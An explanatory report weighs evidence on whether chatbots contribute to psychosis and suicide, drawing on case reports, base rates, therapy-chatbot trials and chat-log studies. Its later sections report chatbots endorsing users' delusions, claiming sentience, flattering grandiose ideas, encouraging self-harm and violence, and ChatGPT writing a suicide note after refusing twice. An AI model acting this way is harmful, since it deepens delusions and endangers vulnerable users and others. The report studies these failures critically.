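Even a detailed case history may not show whether a chatbot caused a user's psychosis. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with a history of depression and anxiety but no previous psychosis or mania. She started using GPT-4o after a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. She was taking a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and wanted to find out whether her brother, who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. Lack of sleep, the stimulant and grief could all have contributed to her psychosis.

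Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that heavy use can also worsen the illness that led to it. Torous says that staying up all night and withdrawing from other people can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. He describes a hypothetical patient whose illness is under control until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them awake night after night. In such a case, some of the damage may come from how long and how late the person talks to the chatbot, so a chatbot that agreed with them less might still do harm.

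### How cases come to light

Cases usually become public because someone believes a chatbot harmed them or a relative, and contacts a support group, a journalist or a lawyer. People who think the chatbot made no difference have little reason to contact anyone. Torous warns that press reports may leave out medical context, such as a family history of schizophrenia. He also complains that people apply the label "AI psychosis" whenever AI is involved at all, which makes it harder to recognise any cases that a chatbot did cause.

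Academic reviews often rely on the same cases. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, took their cases from media accounts, court documents and a collection by Morrin and colleagues, which came largely from outlets such as The New York Times, Rolling Stone and Futurism. One newspaper story can therefore appear in both a case collection and a review, and look like several pieces of evidence. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't possible to tell reliably from existing reports whether AI helped to bring on an illness or was only its theme.

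Lawsuits are an equally poor guide to how often harm occurs. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) states that a court had combined cases about ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. A burst of new filings after such a decision may reflect the legal timetable more than any recent change in what happens to users.

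*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three reasons a count of incidents might rise: people report more of them, more people use the technology, or a given amount of use does more harm. The researchers looked for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. A news-based monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

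The matching entries in a second database, the AI Incident Database, covered two instances of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two general reports. One was about OpenAI's published estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and it added thousands of cases to the count.

Mengesha and colleagues then estimated how much the growth in use had contributed:

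- They calculated that weekly US chatbot users rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
- They assumed that 0.15% of users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in any week, which gave roughly 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
- From OpenAI's test results, they assumed that chatbots handled 60% of these conversations badly until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

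On these assumptions, the number of badly handled conversations rose by two-thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, even though the share handled badly fell from 60% to about a third. If the chatbots had not improved, growth in use alone would have tripled the number, to about 7 million.

These totals are rough and probably too high. The researchers applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots, and OpenAI had measured bad replies in conversations chosen for their difficulty. A bad reply is also very different from a death or an injury. After accounting for uncertainty in their figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimated only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

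Selective reporting can hide cases as well as inflate their number. News databases capture only a fraction of the harm and tend to miss harm that is slow or undramatic. Doctors may not ask about chatbots, and Bergson and colleagues could find only patients whose notes mentioned AI. Clinical opinion may also be moving against Torous. Frank Landymore of Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that more and more doctors link chatbots to psychosis, including leading psychiatrists who have reviewed dozens of patients' files.

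Those psychiatrists know far more about their patients than a newspaper reader does. But files on people who became ill while using a chatbot contain no information about people who used one and stayed well, or who became ill without one. Growth in use doesn't show whether chatbots cause harm either, because it would increase the number of reports whether they harmed a constant share of users or none.

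### Delusions have always taken up new technology

In 1810, John Haslam described a patient named James Tilly Matthews, who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) traces similar beliefs from Matthews to the present. Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000 show that delusions of outside influence and control became more common after radio and television arrived. At an American clinic between 2016 and 2024, 104 of 201 patients with delusions had delusions involving technology, and the odds of having one rose by about 15% a year. Some patients with delusions about the internet had never used it.

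Culture supplies the subject of a delusion while its basic form stays the same, which psychiatrists call pathoplasticity. A person who would once have believed the radio was sending them secret messages might now believe that ChatGPT is. If so, delusions about AI could become much more common without any increase in the number of people with delusions. Torous points out that many patients have believed the television was talking to them, and no one would reasonably say that television causes psychosis.

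Doctors have also reported before that a new technology seemed to make healthy people psychotic. Bokhari and colleagues cite a 2011 Israeli report on three previously well people who developed internet-related psychosis. Loneliness and inexperience with technology appeared to be risk factors.

The history is less helpful when the technology can reply. Torous can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, but he says that "AI really does talk to you". Carlbring and Andersson also accept that a chatbot's ability to respond makes the concern more serious. Besides the 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, Bergson and colleagues found another 28 in the Vanderbilt records who had worked AI into their delusions without any documented chatbot use. Pathoplasticity explains the second group well, but it leaves open whether the chatbots' replies harmed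 the first.

Bokhari and colleagues also admit that the theory can be circular, since any new technology that appears in a delusion seems to confirm it. They suggest researchers should predict which themes will appear and disappear with which technologies. The argument is about delusions, so it does not apply to suicidal users who have none.

### How much harm to expect anyway

ChatGPT alone had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Suppose that they die by suicide at about 9 per 100,000 a year, which is roughly the worldwide rate. The expected number of deaths is then:

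900,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 81,000 a year

That is more than 1,500 deaths a week even if chatbots had no effect. Some of these people would have told ChatGPT how they felt, because so many people use it. Roughly 27 people per 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year, so by the same reasoning about 240,000 users would. The true numbers could be quite different, because ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population.

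In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these percentages meant about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

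To produce these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of the signs, reviewed them with outside mental health experts, and measured how often the signs appeared in real ChatGPT use. Signs this rare are hard to count. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases.

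Suppose 1,000 of every million users were planning suicide. A system that found 800 of them, but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other users, would flag about 1,800 people, and more than half would be false alarms. OpenAI called its estimates an initial analysis that might change materially, and did not publish error rates with them. Some users also showed more than one kind of sign, so adding the percentages would count them more than once.

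OpenAI's February 2026 update gave a higher number of users but no new percentages. If the earlier percentages still applied, about 1.35 million users a week would show signs of suicidal planning and 630,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania. With so many people in crisis using ChatGPT, some would have long conversations with it and then come to harm even if it had no influence on them. But OpenAI did not compare its users with similar people who don't use ChatGPT, or with the same people before they started, so its estimates cannot show whether ChatGPT makes such crises more or less common.

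Base rates also cannot show whether a particular death was a coincidence. Even if 81,000 users would have died without any chatbot effect, a given person may not have been one of them. Only facts about that person can help settle the question. In one case, PolitiFact reported, OpenAI claimed in court that a teenager named Adam Raine had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT.

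The reports also cannot show whether chatbots have raised the suicide rate among users. If ChatGPT increased the rate by 5%, 85,050 users would die by suicide each year instead of 81,000. The roughly 4,000 additional deaths would far outnumber those described in lawsuits and news reports, but an error of 0.5 in the assumed rate of 9 per 100,000 would be enough to hide them. If ChatGPT reduced the rate by 5%, about 4,000 fewer people would die each year, and journalists would still find users who had died after long conversations with it.

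## The view that supportive chatbots help more distressed people than they harm

When a chatbot's kind reply helps someone through a suicidal night, it leads to no lawsuit and usually no news story. People who hold this view think such cases may outnumber the reported harms, because many distressed people have nobody else to talk to. About 137 million Americans, or 40% of the population, live in areas without enough mental health professionals, according to federal estimates reported in The Washington Times (2026).

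In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, the Israeli psychologist Anat Shoshani argues for support that is always available. Therapy happens in weekly sessions, she says, while "panic attacks happen at midnight" and many people spend months on waiting lists. She has a stake in the matter as chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which makes a mental health chatbot.

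People also turn to chatbots for reasons other than cost and waiting lists. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. More than 70% were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. The most common reason for turning to AI, given by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 31% said they couldn't afford professional help. One in five feared the consequences of telling a professional. One respondent's husband had Alzheimer's disease and would have no carer if the respondent went into hospital.

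Making chatbots colder would not remove those fears. Some users would find a person to confide in, but others might tell nobody, so cutting validation could lead to deaths. The argument holds only if talking to a chatbot helps distressed people and validation is part of the reason.

### The Therabot and Kai trials

Researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot they designed to deliver psychotherapy, on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them unlimited access for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that symptoms fell significantly more with Therabot in all three conditions, both at four weeks and at eight. Users sent an average of 260 messages and rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually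 rate their bond with a therapist. Many were the kind of people this argument is about, since almost 75% had no other treatment, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

If a user expressed suicidal thoughts, Therabot displayed a button for calling 911 or a crisis line. According to Crisis Now, the user could also keep talking while the chatbot tried to help with the crisis. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four of the 106 users. At the same rate, a million users would need about 140,000 interventions for safety alone.

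People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so some of Therabot's advantage may have come from hope and attention. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues used a tougher comparison in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (JAMA Network Open, April 2026). They randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to 12 weeks with the chatbot Kai, to weekly group therapy or to a waiting list. Anxiety improved by about 2.2 points more with Kai than in either other group, on a scale from 0 to 21. Depression improved by 2 points more than on the waiting list, on a scale from 0 to 27, but not significantly more than in group therapy. Kai made no difference to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) symptoms.

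The same team's second paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), shows where the advantage came from. It reports on 977 students in a nearly identical trial that began in the same month, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence. The table gives average scores before and after the 12 weeks.

| | Kai | Group therapy | Waiting list |
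|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0–21, lower is better) | 7.2 → 6.3 | 7.5 → 8.7 | 7.5 → 8.7 |
| Depression (0–27, lower is better) | 7.6 → 6.7 | 8.2 → 7.9 | 7.9 → 8.9 |
| Well-being (0–100, higher is better) | 54.9 → 61.4 | 52.4 → 53.1 | 53.0 → 50.4 |

Anxiety fell by less than one point with Kai. More than half of Kai's advantage came from the other students becoming more anxious, during what Shoshani calls a prolonged period of national stress. Keeping people steady through a stressful period is a benefit. But group therapy, in groups of about 20, did no better than the waiting list on anxiety, so outperforming it doesn't show that Kai is as good as effective therapy.

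Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told The Washington Times it was unclear whether students who used the chatbot Kai felt less anxious or depressed. The results look better for students who began the JAMA Network Open trial with clinically significant anxiety. Of those who used Kai, 57.9% fell below the clinical threshold, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list, according to HCPLive. Some may have crossed the threshold with only a small change in score. All outcomes were self-reported, and about 35% of each group had dropped out by the three-month follow-up, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

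The trial excluded students with psychosis, acute suicidality or a severe psychiatric condition needing immediate care, and anyone already in therapy or on psychiatric medication, according to the second paper. During the trial, software scanned messages for warning signs such as suicidal thoughts or severe hopelessness and supplied crisis hotline details. Licensed clinicians reviewed flagged conversations and could contact the student directly. The abstract of the JAMA Network Open trial doesn't report how often they did.

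### Whether the results apply to general chatbots

People the Kai trial excluded can use ChatGPT, and most ChatGPT conversations have no clinician available to step in. Its automatic safeguards may also be less dependable. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* describes a February 2026 study in which OpenAI's health chatbot gave suicide-crisis alerts inconsistently in test cases where users described specific plans to harm themselves.

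Even purpose-built chatbots don't always improve symptoms more than waiting for treatment does. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports a trial of the chatbot Wysa among London patients waiting for NHS talking therapy. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. With only 76 patients, 30 of whom dropped out, the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

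The advantages Shoshani stresses, such as availability at midnight and freedom from judgement, also apply to general chatbots. Lonelier students gained the most from Kai, apparently because they used it more. Its estimated effect on anxiety was 2.9 points for them and 1.1 points for less lonely students. If that holds for ChatGPT, people with the fewest confidants would have the most to lose from a colder version.

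None of these trials compared a more validating chatbot with a less validating one, so they provide little support for the second half of the argument. Dartmouth gives an example of what Therabot might tell a nervous user: "Let's take a step back and ask why you feel that way." A DBT therapist would respond in much the same way, taking the feeling seriously and then starting to examine it. Kai also offers prompts for seeing a problem differently. The trials suggest that warmth combined with therapeutic exercises can help, but they don't show that a chatbot should agree with a user who claims to be a burden. Developers can probably reduce such agreement without losing the warmth, since Chi and colleagues found almost no correlation between soothing a user and endorsing the user's account.

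### What suicidal users say about general chatbots

Some people say a chatbot is the reason they are alive. Varadarajan and colleagues analysed Reddit posts about AI and severe distress, paraphrasing them to protect the people who wrote them. One paraphrased post describes talking to AI every day as "terrible but it's keeping me alive". Danish medical records also describe some patients who used chatbots constructively.

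The researchers based a survey of 202 people on those posts. Just over half of the participants had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Three-quarters of participants found their AI conversations helpful or relieving often or very often, and 3% found them harmful that often. Of the 107 who said staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was very or extremely important to them, 65 said AI helped with this often or almost every time. This is the survey's most direct evidence that a chatbot can hold someone back from self-harm, but it concerns urges in general and doesn't show that AI stopped a particular attempt.

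Participants with suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits as the others but more of every kind of drawback, including reliance on AI and experiences that left them worse off. The researchers also asked about replies that encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged the user from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. Among participants without active suicidal thoughts, 44% had received at least one such reply, compared with 67% of those with active suicidal thoughts and 19 of the 21 who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. How often people used AI made no detectable difference. Sicker people may have received worse replies, or they may have raised riskier subjects or remembered the conversations differently.

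Among the same participants, those who described AI as warm and appropriately validating tended to report better outcomes, while those who said it agreed with everything tended to report worse ones. When asked what mattered most in a reply, participants ranked honesty about uncertainty and limitations first out of seven qualities and emotional warmth last, below respectful pushback. Those who had put off acting on suicidal or self-harm urges were especially likely to say AI had helped them organise their thoughts. These are only correlations, but they give little support to the idea that suicidal users need a chatbot to agree with them.

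Accounts of rescue have the same weaknesses as accounts of harm. The survey recruited people who had used AI for support in the past year, so it could not include anyone who had died and probably missed many who tried it once and found it useless. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, another survey of people who had chosen to use chatbots this way, found that about four in five considered the conversations helpful and 11% reported negative experiences. People who find chatbots unhelpful are less likely to keep using them and therefore to appear in such a survey.

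These accounts also do not establish what would have happened without the chatbot. Suicidal urges often pass. A person who typed to ChatGPT until one faded might otherwise have phoned a friend, fallen asleep or made an attempt, and they may not know which. Their account therefore cannot prove that the chatbot prevented a death, and a grieving family's account that a chatbot caused one has the same limitation.

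### The death of Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop. Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared them with NPR, whose report MPR News published as *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

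Rottenberg used a prompt from Reddit to turn ChatGPT into a therapist called Harry. According to New England Public Media (2026), it gave her reasonable, evidence-based advice about anxiety. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and told her that such thoughts did not define her capacity to heal. It suggested professional help, a safety plan, trusted friends and the 988 crisis line. However, it also wrote a suicide note for her the third time she asked, after refusing twice.

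Reiley's daughter already had a human therapist and was living with parents who were trying hard to help, but none of them knew she was suicidal. Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have spilled over into her relationships with real people, "and she might be alive today".

Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the conversations for NPR, thinks ChatGPT responded to Rottenberg's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. A therapist would have asked about the suicidal thoughts first. Whiteside says Rottenberg's reluctance to tell her therapist "really warranted an exploration of why", and that ChatGPT didn't recognise her shame or help her find a way to tell anyone. ChatGPT sympathised with Rottenberg for months and challenged her very little, which comes close to excessive validation.

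The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues suggests that recommending professional help may not be enough. Nearly 90% of participants had received such a suggestion from AI, but those who received it more often were no more likely to say they had contacted a professional. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with about twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. Those suggestions may work better, or chatbots may make them more often to people who have mentioned someone they trust. Rottenberg's chatbot made both kinds of suggestion.

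Reiley's explanation is plausible, but nobody can know whether her daughter would have told someone else. Rottenberg was deeply ashamed of her illness, according to her mother, and people hid suicidal thoughts from their families long before chatbots existed. Without Harry, she might have confided in her best friend, or she might have had even less support. One finding from the Kai trial is also hard to interpret. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that students who used Kai became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. They may have felt well enough to manage without it, or the chatbot may have replaced care they still needed.

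In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature. If ChatGPT detects talk of suicide or self-harm, trained staff review the situation and can alert a person the user has chosen in advance. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, calls it a step in the right direction, but a small one because users can get around it by switching accounts. The feature may also appeal less to users at higher risk. In the survey, participants with more signs of suicide risk had a weaker preference for replies that offered crisis resources or contact with a person over replies that kept the conversation going.

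### How average benefit can coexist with serious harm

Anxiety fell by an average of 0.9 points among students who used Kai. Every student could have improved by about that much. But the average would be the same if 97% improved by 1.1 points and 3% got worse by 5:

(0.97 × 1.1) − (0.03 × 5) ≈ 0.9

Trials of this size are also likely to miss rare but serious harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, the chance that none of the 336 students assigned to Kai would be harmed is 71%. But at that rate, ChatGPT would seriously harm 1,350 of the 1.35 million users who may show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. The Kai trial also excluded acutely suicidal students, the group in which such harm seems most likely.

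An invented example illustrates the stakes of changing how chatbots respond. Suppose a million people in crisis talk to a chatbot, and 2,000 of them would die by suicide within a year if the chatbot did not exist.

| | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Warm chatbot that often agrees | 300 | 100 | 1,800 |
| Colder chatbot that agrees less | 150 | 20 | 1,870 |
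| Warm chatbot that challenges harmful beliefs and plans | 290 | 40 | 1,750 |

In this example, the warm chatbot that often agrees saves 300 people who would otherwise have died and causes 100 deaths, for a net gain of 200 lives. The families of those who died may find the conversations, but nobody can identify the 300 who were saved. Replacing it with the colder chatbot would prevent 80 of the deaths but lose 150 of the lives saved, which is the outcome that defenders of supportive chatbots fear. Their argument is much weaker against the last option, which keeps nearly all the benefit of the warm chatbot and causes fewer than half as many deaths. The real numbers are unknown, and they could be less favourable for suicidal users than for distressed people in general.

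## What chatbots said in conversations that ended badly

If excessive validation contributes to harm, it should appear in the chat logs of people who were harmed, although finding it there would not prove that it caused the harm. The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a Stanford-led study of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The researchers coded every message they received, whereas lawsuits quote only the passages that lawyers select.

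### The 19 people and their conversations

The researchers found some participants through a survey about chatbots that might unintentionally cause harm, and others through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The participants' logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The typical conversation had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. Two people supplied nearly half of all the messages, so the researchers calculated most of their percentages for each person and then averaged them.

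Every log contained signs of delusional thinking, because the researchers excluded logs without them. About half involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the idea that AI is sentient. After the chatbot explained some physics wrongly, one person came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. The chatbot flattered them for deciding to notify space agencies. Another person showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted their ideas about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded the user that their discovery had put them in danger. A third person, who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

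### How often the replies were sycophantic

The research team, which included a psychiatrist, drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read each message, along with the three before it, and rated how well a code fitted on a scale of 0 to 10. The minimum score for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for the rest.

The first version of *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports in one place that "more than 80%" of chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in another that "more than 70%" did. The team's later summary of the paper gives only the lower figure.

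To check the coding, three researchers judged each of 560 messages for a single code. Gemini's agreement with the majority of them was 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the researchers' agreement with one another was 0.61. Gemini missed only 8 of the 191 matches that the researchers found, but it produced 116 false alarms. In the half of the messages that were chosen at random, Gemini found 49 matches and the researchers found 25, so many of the study's percentages are probably too high.

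The table shows five common chatbot behaviours and how many of Gemini's matches the researchers confirmed.

| Chatbot behaviour | Average share of chatbot messages | Matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praises, encourages or reassures the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
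| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

The first three behaviours all count towards the sycophancy figure, but two of them are not necessarily excessive. One is restating what the user said. Good listeners also do this, often with phrases such as "it sounds like", which the researchers list as a sign of the behaviour. The other, praise and encouragement, includes emotional validation and simple reassurance. A skilled therapist's messages might therefore score highly on both.

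Endorsement of delusions is a much better measure of excessive validation. It appeared at least five times in every log. Even if a quarter of the matches were false alarms, as they were in the small validation sample, the chatbots would have endorsed a delusion in more than a fifth of their messages.

Users also expressed delusions in 15.5% of their messages, while chatbots endorsed delusions in a larger share of theirs. This fits Pollak's observation that chatbots add delusional content of their own. But chatbot replies are often long, and a longer message is more likely to contain at least one delusional statement, so the difference does not show who introduced the ideas.

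### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Gemini flagged 81 user messages as expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Two researchers read all of them and confirmed 69. Only three of the 19 participants sent five or more such messages, so the results describe how chatbots responded to very few people.

Within the next three messages, the chatbot acknowledged the person's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases. It discouraged self-harm or referred the person to outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases.

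A chatbot can acknowledge someone's pain and discourage self-harm in the same reply. The researchers use one message, which asks the user not to "sit in that alone", as their example of both. Sympathy that doesn't discourage self-harm comes closer to excessive validation. It followed between 9.8% (66.2 − 56.4) and 43.6% (100 − 56.4) of the suicidal messages, depending on how often the two responses overlapped. The higher figure would apply if the chatbot offered sympathy every time it failed to discourage self-harm.

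The researchers checked only a sample of the chatbots' replies by hand. They confirmed seven of the ten replies that Gemini had flagged as discouraging self-harm, five of the ten flagged as acknowledging the feelings behind it, and three of the ten flagged as facilitating it. One reply wrongly flagged as facilitating self-harm was a mystical passage about bringing people back from the dead. If the error rate for facilitation also applied to the seven cases of encouragement, about two would be genuine. Even one such reply is a serious failure, but two are too few to show how often chatbots encourage suicidal users.

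Replies to the 82 confirmed messages about violence towards other people were worse. The chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. The first version of the paper also gives 17% for encouragement, probably a mix-up with the discouragement figure, but the later summary keeps 33.3%. One user threatened to kill employees of an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. This is clear action validation. However, only two participants sent five or more violent messages, and Gemini's coding of encouragement was as unreliable here as for self-harm.

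None of the study's 28 codes covers chatbots agreeing that a user is a burden or that their situation is hopeless. In people without delusions, validation seems most likely to contribute to suicide by reinforcing those beliefs. The study therefore gives good evidence that chatbots endorsed delusions, weaker evidence that they occasionally encouraged self-harm, and almost none about whether they agreed with users who expressed despair.

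### Whether these conversations were unusual

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether chatbots treated these 19 people differently from anyone else. Replies to the ordinary forum posts that Chi and colleagues used were also nearly always soothing, so logs from people who came to no harm probably also contain high rates of warmth and reassurance.

Chatbots endorsed delusions so often in these logs partly because of how the cases were selected. The researchers recruited people who said a chatbot had harmed them and kept only the logs that contained delusions. Endorsement is presumably much rarer in ordinary use. Other people may have discussed the same theories with equally agreeable chatbots, lost interest and never volunteered for a study.

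The researchers also found that messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, predicted that a conversation would continue for more than twice as long. They suggest that such messages may draw people into excessive use. However, they compared messages at the same relative point in each conversation, where longer conversations always have more messages left. At the halfway point, for example, a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 left, while one of 100 has 50. The comparison therefore shows little more than that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations. Romance might keep people talking, but people who are already attached to a chatbot might also talk for longer and become romantic as they do.

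### The same conversations with other models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how other models would have replied to the same people, using 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 participants. A model read the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, which GPT-5.1 then scored using 16 of the original codes. For the following user message, the model again read the original conversation, without its own earlier reply.

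The table shows how often some of the models produced four kinds of reply. The researchers tested each kind on a different set of excerpts.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Praises, encourages or reassures | Discourages self-harm | Facilitates self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 97.9% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 64.3% | 16.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 88.6% | 30.0% | 3.0% |
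| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 61.7% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 73.8% | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 86.5% | 25.4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 82.8% | 37.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 76.6% | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 31.1% | 5.7% | 0.0% |

The original chatbots look especially bad because the researchers chose excerpts in which they behaved this way. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions less than half as often when the researchers ran it again. Moore and colleagues add that the original conversations may have involved hidden instructions, memories of earlier chats or a different version of GPT-4o. The repeat test of GPT-4o is therefore a fairer comparison for newer models than the original replies.

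By that standard, OpenAI's models improved greatly, though not steadily. GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, but GPT-5.4 almost never did, and it discouraged self-harm more than twice as often as GPT-4o. Among Google's models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions in 61.9% of replies, up from 47.7% for its predecessor. xAI's Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions more often than any other model in the test, even though it was released in 2026. Companies have since released newer models.

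GPT-5.4 still praised, encouraged or reassured users in 61.7% of its replies, so a model can remain warm while refusing to endorse delusions. This also confirms that the headline sycophancy figure for the original logs is a poor measure of excessive validation. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rarely endorsed delusions and offered much less praise or reassurance. But it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of replies, so making a chatbot less agreeable does not by itself make it better at responding to suicidal users.

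The figures for self-harm are less certain than those for delusions. The excerpts used to test whether models would discourage self-harm came from six people, and those used to test whether models would facilitate it came from five. Models also had to reply to every user message in an excerpt, and some may not have called for discouragement, so 100% is not necessarily the ideal score.

### The effect of a long history

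Longer conversation histories made several of these problems worse. When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 350 more messages from earlier in the same conversation, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and the rate of romantic or companionable replies by about six. The researchers controlled for how often the earlier replies contained the same behaviour, so the model was not simply copying them. They found no clear effect of longer histories on sycophancy or on facilitating harm.

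Most safety tests are short, while the conversations in the Stanford logs sometimes ran to thousands of messages. A model that responds well to a first message may respond less well after weeks of conversation. However, the long histories in DelusionEval contained another chatbot's replies, many of them delusional. GPT-5.4's own replies might never have led the conversation to that point. The test most closely resembles a company replacing the model behind a chatbot mid-conversation.

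Luke Nicholls and colleagues, including Morrin and Pollak, also studied how a conversation's history affects replies to delusional beliefs. According to Moore and colleagues, Nicholls's team gave models the history of a single simulated conversation and coded 200 test items by hand. Human coding avoids an automatic judge's false alarms, but one simulated conversation cannot represent the variety of real ones.

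### Tests with simulated despair

Weilnhammer and colleagues used simulations to test whether chatbots agree with despair, which the chat-log study did not test. Their audit, SIM-VAIL, paired each of five psychological vulnerabilities with each of six things a user might want from a chatbot, making 30 kinds of simulated user. One was a depressed person who felt like a burden and tried to get the chatbot to agree that nothing would improve. Others tried to get it to treat their suffering as admirable, approve of skipping therapy, or agree that suicidal thoughts were just stress.

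Weilnhammer and colleagues used 13 scales, each running from 1 to 10. A high score for belief reinforcement meant repeated or explicit endorsement of harmful beliefs, such as agreeing with "I am a burden." A separate scale covered replies that encouraged self-harm or failed to respond to signs of it. This scoring comes much closer than a single sycophancy score to distinguishing between validating a feeling and validating a belief.

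Simulated users in psychosis or mania drew more concerning replies than depressed ones, so the chatbots seem to have handled despair better than suspicion or grandiosity. One possible reason is that developers have worked hard on recognising suicidal language, while an excited business plan looks harmless. But according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, the instructions barred simulated users from asking for explicit self-harm methods, and conversations lasted no more than ten turns. The audit could not show what happens when a depressed person returns to the same chatbot every night for months.

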